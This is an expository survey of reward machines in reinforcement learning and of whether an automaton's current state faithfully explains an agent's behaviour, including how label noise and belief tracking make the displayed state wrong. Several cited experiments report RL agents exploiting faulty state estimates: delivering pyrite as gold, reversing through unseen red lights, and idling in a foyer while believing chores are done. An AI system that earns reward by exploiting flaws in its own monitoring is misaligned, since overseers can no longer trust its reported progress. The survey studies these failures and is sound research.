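# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's behavior by the state of its reward automaton

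## Reward automata and the state they track

A reward automaton is a finite-state machine that issues the reward in a reinforcement-learning task. It reads facts about the environment, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine", and moves from one internal state to another as the agent completes steps of the task. Its current state is therefore a short record of what the agent has done so far. People usually choose the facts and name the steps, so the record is easy to put into words and show to an observer as an account of the agent's behavior, such as "it has the coffee and is now going to the office." A statement like this, read off the current automaton state, is a *state explanation*. McIlraith (2021), in *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on the best-known kind of reward automaton, presented one such machine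 as a "more human interpretable concept of what the agent is trying to do". How well the automaton state describes what the agent is trying to do depends on what the state contains and when it changes.

### Why some rewards need memory

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it finds itself in some environment state s, for example a position on a map, and takes an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number, the reward r(s, a, s′). The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state; in most present-day systems a trained neural network computes it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, in which every step of delay costs a factor γ, the discount factor, a number between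 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the agent receives only a reward of 1 for its fourth action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that reward is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the start. If the agent wastes two steps on the way, the reward is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A policy trained on a reward for arriving will therefore still tend to take the short route.

Writing the reward as r(s, a, s′) assumes that it depends only on the current transition. Researchers call such a reward Markovian. Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again. The agent should receive the reward only for the whole sequence, but a closed freezer may look the same before and after. Camacho and colleagues point out that when reward depends on history,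 the optimal solution may no longer be a policy over current states. In general, it is a rule that maps entire histories to actions.

A programmer writing such a reward would add a variable. McIlraith's lecture shows the code for a patrol task in which the agent must visit A, B, C and D in order. A variable named "count" starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the agent reaches A, then 2 at B and 3 at C. When the agent reaches D with the count at 3, the function returns a reward of 1 and resets the count to 0. Because the variable has only four possible values, the code can be drawn as a finite-state machine, with a node for each value and an arrow for each rule that changes it. This machine gives exactly the same rewards as the code.

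### The reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced this construction under the name *reward machine* in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that since somebody has to write the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the learning algorithm. The definition below follows the tidier version in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020).

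The designer first fixes a set P of propositions, which are statements about the environment that are true or false at each step. A reward machine over P then consists of:

- a finite set U of states, with one of them, u₀, as the start state;
- a finite set F of terminal states, which end the task (F is empty for a task that never ends);
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current automaton state u and the set σ of propositions that are now true, and returns the next automaton state;
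- a reward function δᵣ.

The machine receives information about the environment only through a *labelling function* L, which maps each transition (s, a, s′) to the set σ of true propositions, also called the labels. In a simulated grid, L can be a lookup of what lies on each cell. On a robot, it would be a sensor or a trained classifier, whose labels can be wrong.

Reward machines come in two forms, which differ in δᵣ. In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number, so the automaton state and the current labels together determine the reward. In the general form, δᵣ(u) is a reward function over (s, a, s′), and the machine switches reward functions as it changes state. For example, the state "has the coffee" could output a function that deducts the agent's remaining distance from the office at every step. The reward would then vary from step to step while the automaton state stayed the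 same. The general form includes the simple one, because a machine can output a reward function that looks up the labels of (s, a, s′) and returns the corresponding number.

Definitions vary slightly between papers. The 2018 definition assigns a reward function to each pair of automaton states, the one the machine leaves and the one it enters, and its labelling function takes only the environment state as input. Recent work often keeps the pairs but assigns each a number instead of a function, as *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) does. In every version, the agent acts at each step, L returns the labels, the machine moves to δᵤ(u, σ), and the agent collects the reward.

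Many steps leave the machine where it was. In what follows, an *event* is a change in the propositions that moves the automaton to a different state, and the run of steps during which the state stays the same is an *interval between events*. (Toro Icarte and colleagues use "event" more loosely, for the propositions themselves.)

### The office gridworld and the coffee machine

The standard example is an office on a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee by stepping on one of two coffee cells, picks up the mail on another cell, and delivers what it carries by stepping on the office cell. Some cells hold decorations, which the agent breaks if it steps on them, and four others are marked A, B, C and D. Each of these features has a proposition that is true when the agent stands on a cell with that feature.

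The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. In its reward machine, u₀ means "no coffee yet", u₁ means "has the coffee", and the two terminal states are here named *delivered* and *broken*.

| Automaton state | Labels | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | broken | 0 |
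| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | broken | 0 |

This is a simple reward machine, and it is sparse because only one row gives a nonzero reward. Reaching the office in u₀ has no effect, and neither does a second visit to a coffee cell in u₁. The mail and the four marked cells have no effect in any state.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short episode in this grid that is easy to follow by hand. Decorations play little part in the paper's version of the task, and the agent meets none on the way. The agent starts at column 4, row 6, one cell to the right of a coffee cell and two cells above the office. The table lists the automaton state after the machine reads each row's labels. The last column is an illustration with one sentence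 for each automaton state, and a display would look up the sentence for the current state.

| Step | Move | Position | Labels | Automaton state | Reward | Sentence shown to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | – | "It has no coffee and is going to get some." |
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 | "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." |
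| 2 | right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 | "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." |
| 3 | down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 | "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." |
| 4 | down | (4, 4) | office | delivered | 1 | "It has delivered the coffee." |

The agent is on cell (4, 6) at steps 0 and 2, with the same labels both times, but the correct move is left on the first visit and down on the second. A policy that depends only on position must use the same action probabilities on both visits. If it always goes left there, the agent will not reach the office by this route, and if it always goes down, the agent will arrive without this coffee. The reward also depends on more than the agent's position and move. The final move from (4, 5) to (4, 4) gives a reward of 1 here, but would have given 0 if the agent had skipped the coffee.

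The sentence changes only at the episode's two events. It stays the same from step 1 to step 3, and would have done so even if the agent had turned back toward the mail room at step 2, provided that the agent broke nothing on the way. The automaton has recorded that the agent "has the coffee", but "is now going to the office" is not in the automaton. A person who knows the task infers it because the office is the next place where a reward is available.

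### The product of environment and automaton

The agent can handle the double visit to (4, 6) if it treats the environment state and the automaton state as one state, the pair ⟨s, u⟩. The set of all such pairs is the *product* of the two state sets. With 108 office cells and two non-terminal automaton states, there are 216 pairs in which the agent may have to choose a move. The cell (4, 6) appears in two of them, ⟨(4, 6), u₀⟩ and ⟨(4, 6), u₁⟩, so a policy of the form π(a | s, u) can select left in one and down in the other.

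The pairs follow ordinary transition probabilities. If the agent takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and the task is not yet over, then

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The only randomness therefore comes from the environment. Once s′ is known, the labelling function determines the labels, the labels and u determine the next automaton state, and δᵣ determines the reward. Reward in the product depends only on the current step because u already captures everything in the history that affects the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) says that the machine keeps as much memory as is needed to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markovian one.

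Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy over the pairs earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task with the machine attached. Standard learning algorithms therefore apply without modification, and those guaranteed to find an optimal policy will also find one for the history-dependent task. The agent must have access to the true labelling function so that it can track u correctly, a condition that Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. Under this condition, u is all that an optimal agent needs to know about the past. Whether and how a particular trained policy uses u depends on the training method.

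The state u also records very little of the history. Every history in which the agent has picked up coffee, has not yet delivered it and has broken nothing ends in u₁, whichever of the two coffee cells the agent used and however long it took. The automaton discards such details because they don't affect the reward. For a task whose parts come in a fixed order, Li and colleagues describe the automaton state as memory of which subgoals the agent has completed. A *subgoal* is an event that would bring the automaton closer to the end of the task.

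A reward machine can distinguish between histories only where a regular expression, the kind of pattern that a finite-state machine can recognize, could do so. Any Markovian reward needs just one automaton state, and counting to three takes a few more. No reward machine can express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of how often something has happened, because each number would require its own state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that reward machines cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence, whereas linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "always", can. Reward machines can still be used for endless tasks. The patrol machine can run forever and give a reward of 1 for each round, but it cannot express a requirement like "return to A infinitely often", which no finite stretch of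 behavior could satisfy or violate.

### Where the machines come from

Designers built the first reward machines by hand, like the one for the coffee task. They can also write a formula and have software translate it. Camacho and colleagues show that several variants of temporal logic, along with regular expressions, convert into finite automata that accept exactly the histories satisfying the formula, and that attaching rewards to such an automaton yields a reward machine. In one of their examples, from a game world modelled on Minecraft, the agent has to build a bridge by gathering wood and iron, in either order, and only then using the factory.

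Other methods learn the machine from experience. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues did this in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for environments the agent sees only in part, so that the learned machine could serve as the agent's memory. Parac and colleagues learn machines from traces, the sequences of labels from past episodes, even when the detectors that produce the labels make mistakes.

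Language models can now write the machines too. In Parac and Ardon's system, a language model turns a plain-English task description into propositions and a machine, and a second model that can interpret images acts as the labelling function. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes the machine, the code for the labelling function, and a natural-language instruction for each automaton state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent's policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, which is meant to help the agent and let it reuse what it has learned on related tasks. Although these instructions tell the agent what to do, they could be used almost unchanged in the last column of the table above to tell an observer what the agent is doing.

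## The claim that the automaton state explains behavior

Researchers developed reward automata mainly to make learning faster. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the automaton to split up the problem, to add intermediate rewards, and to work out what reward an experience would have earned in other automaton states. Many authors also call the automaton interpretable, often in a single sentence of the introduction. Some mean that the task is interpretable, some mean that the trained agent is, and some don't specify.

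### What authors call readable

The most careful claims are that the machine explains the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) presents machines that the agent can learn during training, and says that a learned machine provides a "step for step explanation for the task". In its running example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the left inner office, 2 for then reaching the right one, and 10 for returning to its starting position. A user who reads the machine learns this order, which the paper describes as "what the agent needs to do", but not whether the agent follows it. *RLAF* (2025) likewise calls reward machines "an interpretable mechanism" for encoding rewards that depend on history. Creus Castanver and colleagues found their generated machines "both interpretable and easily modifiable", because the machines follow a plain-language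 specification.

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) write that "each RM [reward machine] state encodes a different completion degree of the task". In the 2026 successor paper, Parac and colleagues write that each state encodes "how far the agent has advanced toward the goal". These descriptions fit the coffee task well, but they fit less well when the agent must fetch both coffee and mail, in either order, before going to the office. One automaton state then means that the agent has only the coffee, and another means that it has only the mail. The agent is equally far along in both states, with one item left to fetch, but it should go to a different place in each.

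Both papers also list the interpretability of learned policies among the open problems of reinforcement learning, then introduce reward machines as a way to address some of these problems. A reader could easily conclude that the machines make policies interpretable, but the 2026 paper later calls only the machine's structure interpretable.

Claims that a reward automaton helps explain an agent's behavior go back at least to 2019. *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) trained two robots to cook and serve hot dogs, using rewards from automata derived from temporal-logic formulas. It called a readable reward "a key component in understanding the behavior of an RL agent". *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) made the stronger claim that its automaton lets an observer "easily interpret the deep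 RL solution in a high-level manner" and judge how close to optimal it is. One of its test cases was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent must use ladders and a rope to reach a key before it can open a door. The software infers the automaton from the agent's exploration, including steps that earn no points. The algorithm needs only arbitrary identifiers for the objects on the screen, and the paper adds names like "rope" and "key" to make the example easier to follow.

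Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, wrote that an inferred automaton lets a practitioner "more easily reason about what the agent is learning". In their method, the agent learns a policy for the rewards given by its current inferred automaton, and revises the automaton when experience contradicts it. Someone who inspects the automaton during training can therefore see which reward the agent is currently learning to collect, even if that reward is wrong. The automaton doesn't show which moves the agent has learned.

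In *Learning and planning with logical automata* (2021), Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues learn policies from expert demonstrations. They call the policies themselves "interpretable and manipulable" because an automaton models how the agent's high-level actions interact. However, *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021), which expresses strategies as short logical formulas, lists a 2019 automaton method by Araki's group among those with "complex outputs".

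The experiments in these papers mostly measured how well the agents learned:

| Work | What the authors call readable | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Serlin and colleagues | the reward, as a help in understanding the agent | task success, safety during training, success at leaving each automaton state |
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | the trained agent's solution | training iterations needed |
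| Xu and colleagues | what the agent is learning | speed of convergence to an optimal policy |
| Parac and colleagues | the structure of the machine | learning performance with noisy labels |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | the generated machines | rewards and success rates; correctness of the machines, as scored by a language model |
| Krug and Neider | the task | learning performance compared with existing methods |

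None of these measurements involves a person who reads an automaton and then answers questions about the agent.

### Explaining the task and explaining the policy

A *task explanation* describes what earns a reward, and a *policy explanation* describes why the trained agent acts as it does. A reward machine is a task explanation by construction, and it remains one whatever the agent does. For example, an untrained agent that moves at random through the office will eventually step on a coffee cell. The automaton then moves to u₁, and the display reads "It has the coffee and is now going to the office", although the agent is still moving at random.

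Li, Serlin and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. They use interpretability both to check that the agent's objective matches what people want and to understand "how and why the learned policy makes certain decisions". Their readable reward serves the first use directly. For the second, they added a safety mechanism rather than formally verifying the policy. Whenever the policy's chosen action would lead to a forbidden state, the mechanism corrects it, changing it as little as possible. The constraints for this correction come from the automaton's transitions into failure states. The automaton in this system therefore helps produce the robots' movements through the correction, which a statement about the current subgoal would leave out.

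### Automata in surveys of explainable reinforcement learning

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning disagree about where automata belong. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorted more than 250 papers first by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Papers on reward machines by Camacho, Toro Icarte and their colleagues appear under explanations of the policy, in a group called "Human-readable MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task's states, actions, transitions and rewards. The idea behind the group is that users who understand this description will understand the policy better. Saulières notes that the automaton papers are "not directly focused on explainability".

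Saulières classifies *DeepSynth* separately, among policies that are understandable in themselves, because he regards its automaton as a representation of the policy. The two kinds of work are still similar, since in both a learning algorithm finds a policy over pairs of environment and automaton states, and the automaton does not specify the individual moves. He also cites two papers that convert a trained neural network into a Moore machine, a finite-state machine that here outputs an action in each state. A reward machine has a similar structure but outputs rewards.

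*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explaining the environment from explaining the agent's decisions. In reinforcement learning the environment includes the rewards, so explaining a reward machine means explaining part of the environment, whereas explaining why the agent walked to the office means explaining a sequence of decisions. The paper allows explanations of decisions to cite the agent's task and goals as influences. The automaton state can therefore be part of an explanation of the agent's decisions, provided that it influenced them.

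*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by whether they explain the agent's decision-making model, the reward, the input state or the task. A reward automaton as a whole fits best under the reward. Its current state looks more like the task category, which covers methods that show how an agent divides a task into subtasks. Many agents in that category have two levels, and the upper level sends the lower one a signal for the current subtask. An observer who sees this signal sees a command that the lower level has received. The state of a reward automaton, by contrast, is only a record of past events, which the policy may or may not use.

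### Describing, predicting and naming a cause

An explanation that cites the automaton state can serve three purposes, and the sentence "It has the coffee and is now going to the office" seems to serve all three.

The sentence is a description when the observer learns from it that the agent has the coffee, which anyone can check against a recording of the episode. It is a prediction when it leads the observer to expect the agent at the office next. Qing and colleagues describe a standard way to test explanations used for prediction, in which users say what the agent will do and their answers are compared with its actual choices. The sentence is a causal claim if the observer takes it to mean that the agent is moving down *because* it has the coffee. Testing this requires an intervention, in which someone changes the automaton state, leaves the agent on the same cell, and checks whether its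 move changes.

An explanation can predict an agent's behavior without identifying its cause. A state explanation can predict the agent's next stop even if the policy ignores the automaton, just as a weather forecast can predict a traffic jam without any information about the drivers' plans. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produces the agent's actions. This is stricter than the "fidelity" that Qing and colleagues define, which is how accurately an explanation portrays the agent's behavior. An explanation that predicts correctly could satisfy their definition and still be wrong about the cause.

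### The case for showing the state

The automaton state has considerable advantages as an explanation. It is exact as long as the labels and the machine are correct, whereas many explanations of neural networks come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the network. It also takes little computation, because the display needs only one lookup to update the state and another to find the sentence, and it doesn't need access to the network's weights. The state is available at every step, including when the agent does something strange. A display shows one state at a time, so it stays short even if the machine is large. The full automaton for cooking hot dogs, for example, has 22 nodes and 43 edges, which would be hard to take in all at once.

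Another advantage is that the automaton uses the designer's vocabulary, so nobody has to guess what a node stands for. This depends on the labelling function. Krug and Neider's machines don't use one and instead test the raw environment state with arithmetic formulas. That saves the designer work, but a reader may have to figure out that a certain range of coordinates is the left inner office.

The state should also fit the behavior of a well-trained agent, since discounting favors short routes to the reward. If the office is the only place left to visit, the explanation "is now going to the office" is probably correct.

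The hot-dog experiment by Li, Serlin and colleagues gives some evidence that automaton states are useful for studying a policy. They gave the policy the automaton state as an input. At intervals during training, they set the automaton to each state in turn and ran the policy 30 times from there, for 100 steps with the serving robot and 200 with the cooking robot. They recorded how often the robot moved the automaton out of that state, and how quickly. Moving the arm to a given position was the easiest stage to learn. Switching the grill on took longer to learn. They attributed this to the reward, because the robot received none until the switch flipped, while other stages rewarded it for getting closer. Applying ketchup took the most steps and succeeded less often than the other stages.

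The states thus helped the authors find where the robot was having trouble and suggest a reason. But the authors measured whether the robot completed each stage, and two policies could leave a state equally often and equally fast while taking different paths.

### Five conditions

Suppose an observer sees the agent move down from (4, 6), reads the sentence about the office, and concludes that the agent is moving down because it has the coffee and is heading for the office. This conclusion is justified if five conditions hold:

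1. The displayed state is correct.
2. The state identifies one subgoal.
3. The policy depends on the state.
4. The subgoal accounts for the actions taken between events.
5. The reader draws the right conclusion from the display.

A description such as "it has the coffee" requires only that the state be correct and that the reader take it as a record of the past. A prediction of the next event also requires that the state identify one subgoal and that the agent be competent enough to reach it. Only a causal claim requires every condition on the list. The coffee task shows what goes wrong when each condition fails.

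The automaton state can be incorrect. If a robot's camera mistakes an empty cup for a full one, the automaton moves to u₁ and the display reads "It has the coffee and is now going to the office." If the policy receives the same mistaken state, the robot may well take the empty cup to the office. The display is then right about the destination, so an observer who watches only where the robot goes will not notice that the claim about the coffee is false.

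In u₁ of the coffee task, the office is the only event that brings the automaton closer to completion. In the task with coffee and mail, the start state has two such events. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024) shows two starting positions for this task, one from which fetching the coffee first is shorter and one from which fetching the mail first is shorter. The automaton allows both orders, so it cannot explain which one the agent will follow. A display has to mention both errands or show one that may be wrong. The hot-dog experiment has a different problem, which is that the serving robot cannot bring about the next event. Its first state ends only when a customer and a finished hot dog are both present, and the robot should stay still until then.

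The display can be correct even when the policy ignores the automaton state. Suppose every training episode starts on (3, 7), directly above the coffee cell. The agent can learn to go down from (3, 7), right from (3, 6), and down from (4, 6) and (4, 5). This route passes over the coffee and ends at the office, and a policy that sees only the agent's position can follow it. The display is correct at every step, and its prediction comes true. But having the coffee is not why the agent goes to the office. If someone places it on (4, 6) without coffee, it will still walk down to the office, while the display reads "It has no coffee and is going to get some."

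**Actions that the subgoal does not account for.** Suppose the policy does use the automaton state, and the agent takes a long route to the office with its coffee. It may be avoiding a decoration, or it may never have learned the shorter route. The state is u₁ in both cases, so the explanation is the same. The subgoal of reaching the office explains where the agent ends up, and perhaps most of its moves, but not the detour that the observer wanted to know about.

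A person standing in the corridor may read on the robot's display that it is going to the office and assume that it will steer around people on the way. The reward automaton has no proposition for people, so the reward does not depend on them. The person can therefore be wrong about what the robot will do next, even if everything on the display is true and the robot is heading for the office for exactly the reason given.

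No published study appears to have shown people the current state of a reward automaton and tested what they concluded from it. The closest display is a figure by Li, Serlin and colleagues that prints the automaton state above each robot's path, for readers of the paper. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) is the closest user study, but it covers a different kind of reward information. It tested 124 people on their understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. Some explanations were saliency maps, which highlight what the agent is attending to, and others were bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected. Only participants given both understood the agent significantly better than the control group.

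## Whether the displayed state is correct

The displayed state can be wrong because the labelling function supplied a wrong label. The automaton may also be wrong, especially if a learning algorithm or a language model produced it. The displayed state can be wrong more often than the labels are, because the automaton carries each labelling mistake forward into later states.

### One false alarm

Suppose a robot's coffee detector has a 1% chance of falsely reporting coffee at each step it spends outside the coffee cells. The robot searches for 50 steps without reaching a coffee cell. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The first false alarm moves the automaton to u₁, and the display reads "It has the coffee and is now going to the office", although the robot has no coffee.

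At the next step the detector will almost certainly report no coffee, but the display will not change, because the automaton has no transition from u₁ back to u₀. If the robot then walks to the office, the display will read "It has delivered the coffee." After t steps of searching, the state is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Over the 50 steps, the state is wrong for about 11 steps on average, compared with half a step for a display of the detector's latest reading.

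A detector that misses 1% of real pickups does less damage, because it can fail on only one step per pickup and the robot can step on the coffee cell again. Both kinds of error last for the reason given in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024): each state estimate builds on the one before, so an error affects all later estimates.

How long an error lasts depends on the machine. Parac and Ardon instruct their language model to add a backward transition wherever a condition can become false again, as with an open drawer. A false report of an open drawer then lasts only until the detector reports the drawer closed. The coffee task's machine could work this way if it had a proposition for coffee in the robot's hand, but the robot would need a sensor to detect it. Backward transitions also allow a single missed detection to undo progress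 that the robot has really made.

Small error rates add up quickly in longer tasks. Parac and Ardon tested this on a grid with six colored shapes, where the agent had to visit the red shapes first, then the blue, then the green. They flipped each label at random with a fixed probability per step. Flip rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5% made the tracked state wrong in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes.

These calculations and tests assume independent errors, but a real classifier's errors often depend on its input. If a poster resembles a coffee machine, the classifier may raise a false alarm every time the robot passes the poster and none anywhere else. The chance of a wrong state then depends mainly on the robot's route, which the policy determines.

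### True of the agent, false of the world

If the policy takes the tracked state as an input, a false detection of coffee can send the robot to the office without any, as in the earlier case of the empty cup. The displayed state then correctly explains why the robot went to the office, even though it is wrong about the robot having coffee.

Li and colleagues built a small example of this. A mining robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It assigns each cell a probability of containing gold, and it assigns 0.6 to one cell that contains pyrite. The simplest tracking method treats any event with a probability of at least 0.5 as having happened, so when the robot digs there, the automaton moves to the "has gold" state. Agents trained with this method often dug at that cell and went straight to the depot without any gold.

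Suppose instead that the policy relies on its own perception, such as a camera image of the robot's gripper, while separate software tracks the automaton state for the display. If that software wrongly detects that the robot has picked up coffee, the display will show the robot going to the office while it is still looking for coffee. The explanation is then wrong about both the world and the agent, but an observer could at least notice the error because the robot's path doesn't match the display.

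Many policies could use either the history of observations or the estimated automaton state. In Li and colleagues' framework, the policy receives both, so we can't tell from the inputs alone which one a particular move depends on.

Training can also lead an agent toward situations in which the tracked state is wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, describe a vehicle that must cross an intersection to collect a package and then return home, with a penalty for running a red light. The vehicle sees only what is ahead, so it cannot see the light when it crosses in reverse. If the light is green more often than red, the most likely label for a reverse crossing is "no violation", so the tracked state will not record a violation. In the 2024 experiments, agents trained with this kind of tracking often reversed through the red light. A detector's error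 rate may therefore be much lower on random or human driving than under the trained policy.

### Keeping a probability for each state

Instead of committing to one state, the software can keep a probability for every automaton state. Researchers call this set of probabilities a *belief*, here written b. At each step the detector supplies a probability P(σ) for each possible set of labels σ, and the software computes the new belief as

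b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · P(σ), summed over all pairs (u, σ) with δᵤ(u, σ) = u′.

Parac and colleagues work through this for the coffee task with a sensor that is right 99% of the time, both on coffee cells and elsewhere. Two of the 108 cells have coffee. If the robot is equally likely to be on any cell, then out of 10,800 steps it spends 200 on coffee cells, where the sensor fires 198 times, and 10,600 elsewhere, where it fires 106 times. The sensor is correct in 198 of the 304 cases where it fires, or about 65%. After it fires once, the belief is about 65% for u₁ and 35% for u₀, whereas an automaton driven directly by the sensor would be in u₁.

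Another error arises because the update treats every reading as a new, independent chance that the event has happened. If the robot in the example then pushes against a wall and stays on the same cell while the sensor keeps reporting coffee, the belief in u₁ rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%. But if the sensor's mistakes depend on the cell, the repeated readings add no information, and the belief should stay at 65%.

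Accurate labels do not prevent this. Li and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a household robot that must make sure three kitchen chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot cannot see the kitchen from outside. At every step outside, the best possible detector correctly assigns "the dishes are washed" a probability of 1/3. But after t steps the update gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ that the dishes have been washed, which is 98% after ten steps. In the 2024 experiments, agents that used this method often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen, while their belief showed all the chores as probably done.

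Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model to estimate the automaton state directly from the history. In three of their four environments, the model was a neural network trained on 2,000 episodes of random behavior, with the true states provided. In all four, their method gave the true state more probability than the alternative methods did, and agents that used it learned about as well as agents with access to the true labels. The accuracy tests also used random behavior, so they don't show how accurate the estimates are when the agent follows a trained policy. Each new automaton also needs its own network and examples of true states, whereas a coffee detector can be used for any task that involves coffee.

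Parac and Ardon keep the step-by-step update but add knowledge about which labels can occur together. Every object on their grid has a color and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is probably a mistake. In their worked example, the task is to reach a red object. A report of "red" alone leaves 94% of the belief on the start state, while a report of "red" and "circle" together moves 84% of it to the completed state.

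This information made a large difference on the task with six shapes:

| Flip rate per label | Success with a single tracked state | Success with independent updating | Success with added knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

Keeping probabilities does not in itself improve on tracking a single state. Independent updating did worse because it spread the belief too thinly over the states for the policy to learn from it. The better method also needs an estimate of how often the detector errs. When the true flip rate was 5%, assuming 10% reduced success to zero, but assuming 2.5% did no harm.

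### What to display when the state is uncertain

After the single alarm, a display that shows only the most probable state would still read "It has the coffee and is now going to the office," although the probability that it has the coffee is 65%. "It probably has the coffee (65%)" would be more accurate. The display could also give the evidence, as in "The coffee detector fired once, 40 steps ago." That sentence is true even if the alarm was false, and it lets a reader who knows how reliable the detector is judge the alarm.

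A percentage helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning the robot has the coffee in about 65% of the cases where the display shows 65%. The kitchen robot's 98% looks better supported than a plain "done" but is just as misleading. Developers can check calibration by comparing displayed percentages with what was true in recorded episodes. These recordings should come from the trained policy, for the reason given in the red-light example.

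Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates beliefs in this way, but they found little practical effect on the agent's return in their experiments. A policy can learn during training that a belief of 96% is often wrong and act accordingly, but a person reading the display without that training may take the 96% at face value.

Uncertainty also affects the part of the sentence about where the robot is going. In the gold-mining task, agents with a better-founded belief dug at several different cells before going to the depot, which raised their chance of having gold. Suppose such an agent has dug once and has a 60% belief that it found gold. The most probable automaton state gives the sentence "It has the gold and is going to the depot", but the agent is walking to another cell to dig again. A correct explanation would be "It has probably found gold and is digging elsewhere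 to make sure." Neither of the automaton's two non-terminal states matches this sentence, so the designer would have to write extra sentences for uncertain beliefs and check them against the policy's behavior.

Li and colleagues suggest that their methods "elucidate the internal decision-making process of RL agents". The policy receives the belief as a separate, readable input, so a display can show exactly what that input was at each step, but not how the policy used it.

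### Machines and detectors from language and vision models

When language and vision models supply both the machine and the labels, most of the measured errors are in the labels. Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B for both. It wrote machines for 12 tasks, ten times each, using propositions it also wrote. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six machines were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. A program can detect such faults before anyone sees a display.

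With the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were correct when the model first split the task into independent parts. When the researchers asked for a single machine covering the whole task, the model failed all ten times on three of the four robot-manipulation tasks. The robot could complete those three tasks in more than one order.

The accuracy of the labels varied widely, even within one scene. The following figures are for images of a robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube:

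| Proposition | Share of images where it is true | Labels that were correct | "True" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% |
| window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% |

A detector that never reported an open window would have been right 63.9% of the time, more often than the model was. A user could trust a display based on this machine about the cube but not about the window, and the display's wording would not show this difference.

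On the grid of colored shapes, 99.6% of the model's labels were correct. Parac and Ardon also trained a smaller network on these labels to use while the agent runs, and this network removed nearly all the remaining errors. Training a smaller network did not help with the window, where accuracy was 58.3% afterward.

Developers cannot reliably detect these problems from the agents' success rates. On the task of opening both the drawer and the window, agents that used the improved belief succeeded 98% of the time, as often as agents with perfect labels. On the task of closing and locking both, they succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% for agents with perfect labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same vision-model labels. To find out whether the displayed state of the window is correct, developers have to compare it with the window's actual state.

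Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a detector in the traffic-light environment, without training it for the task. It estimated the automaton state nearly as well as a network trained on true labels.

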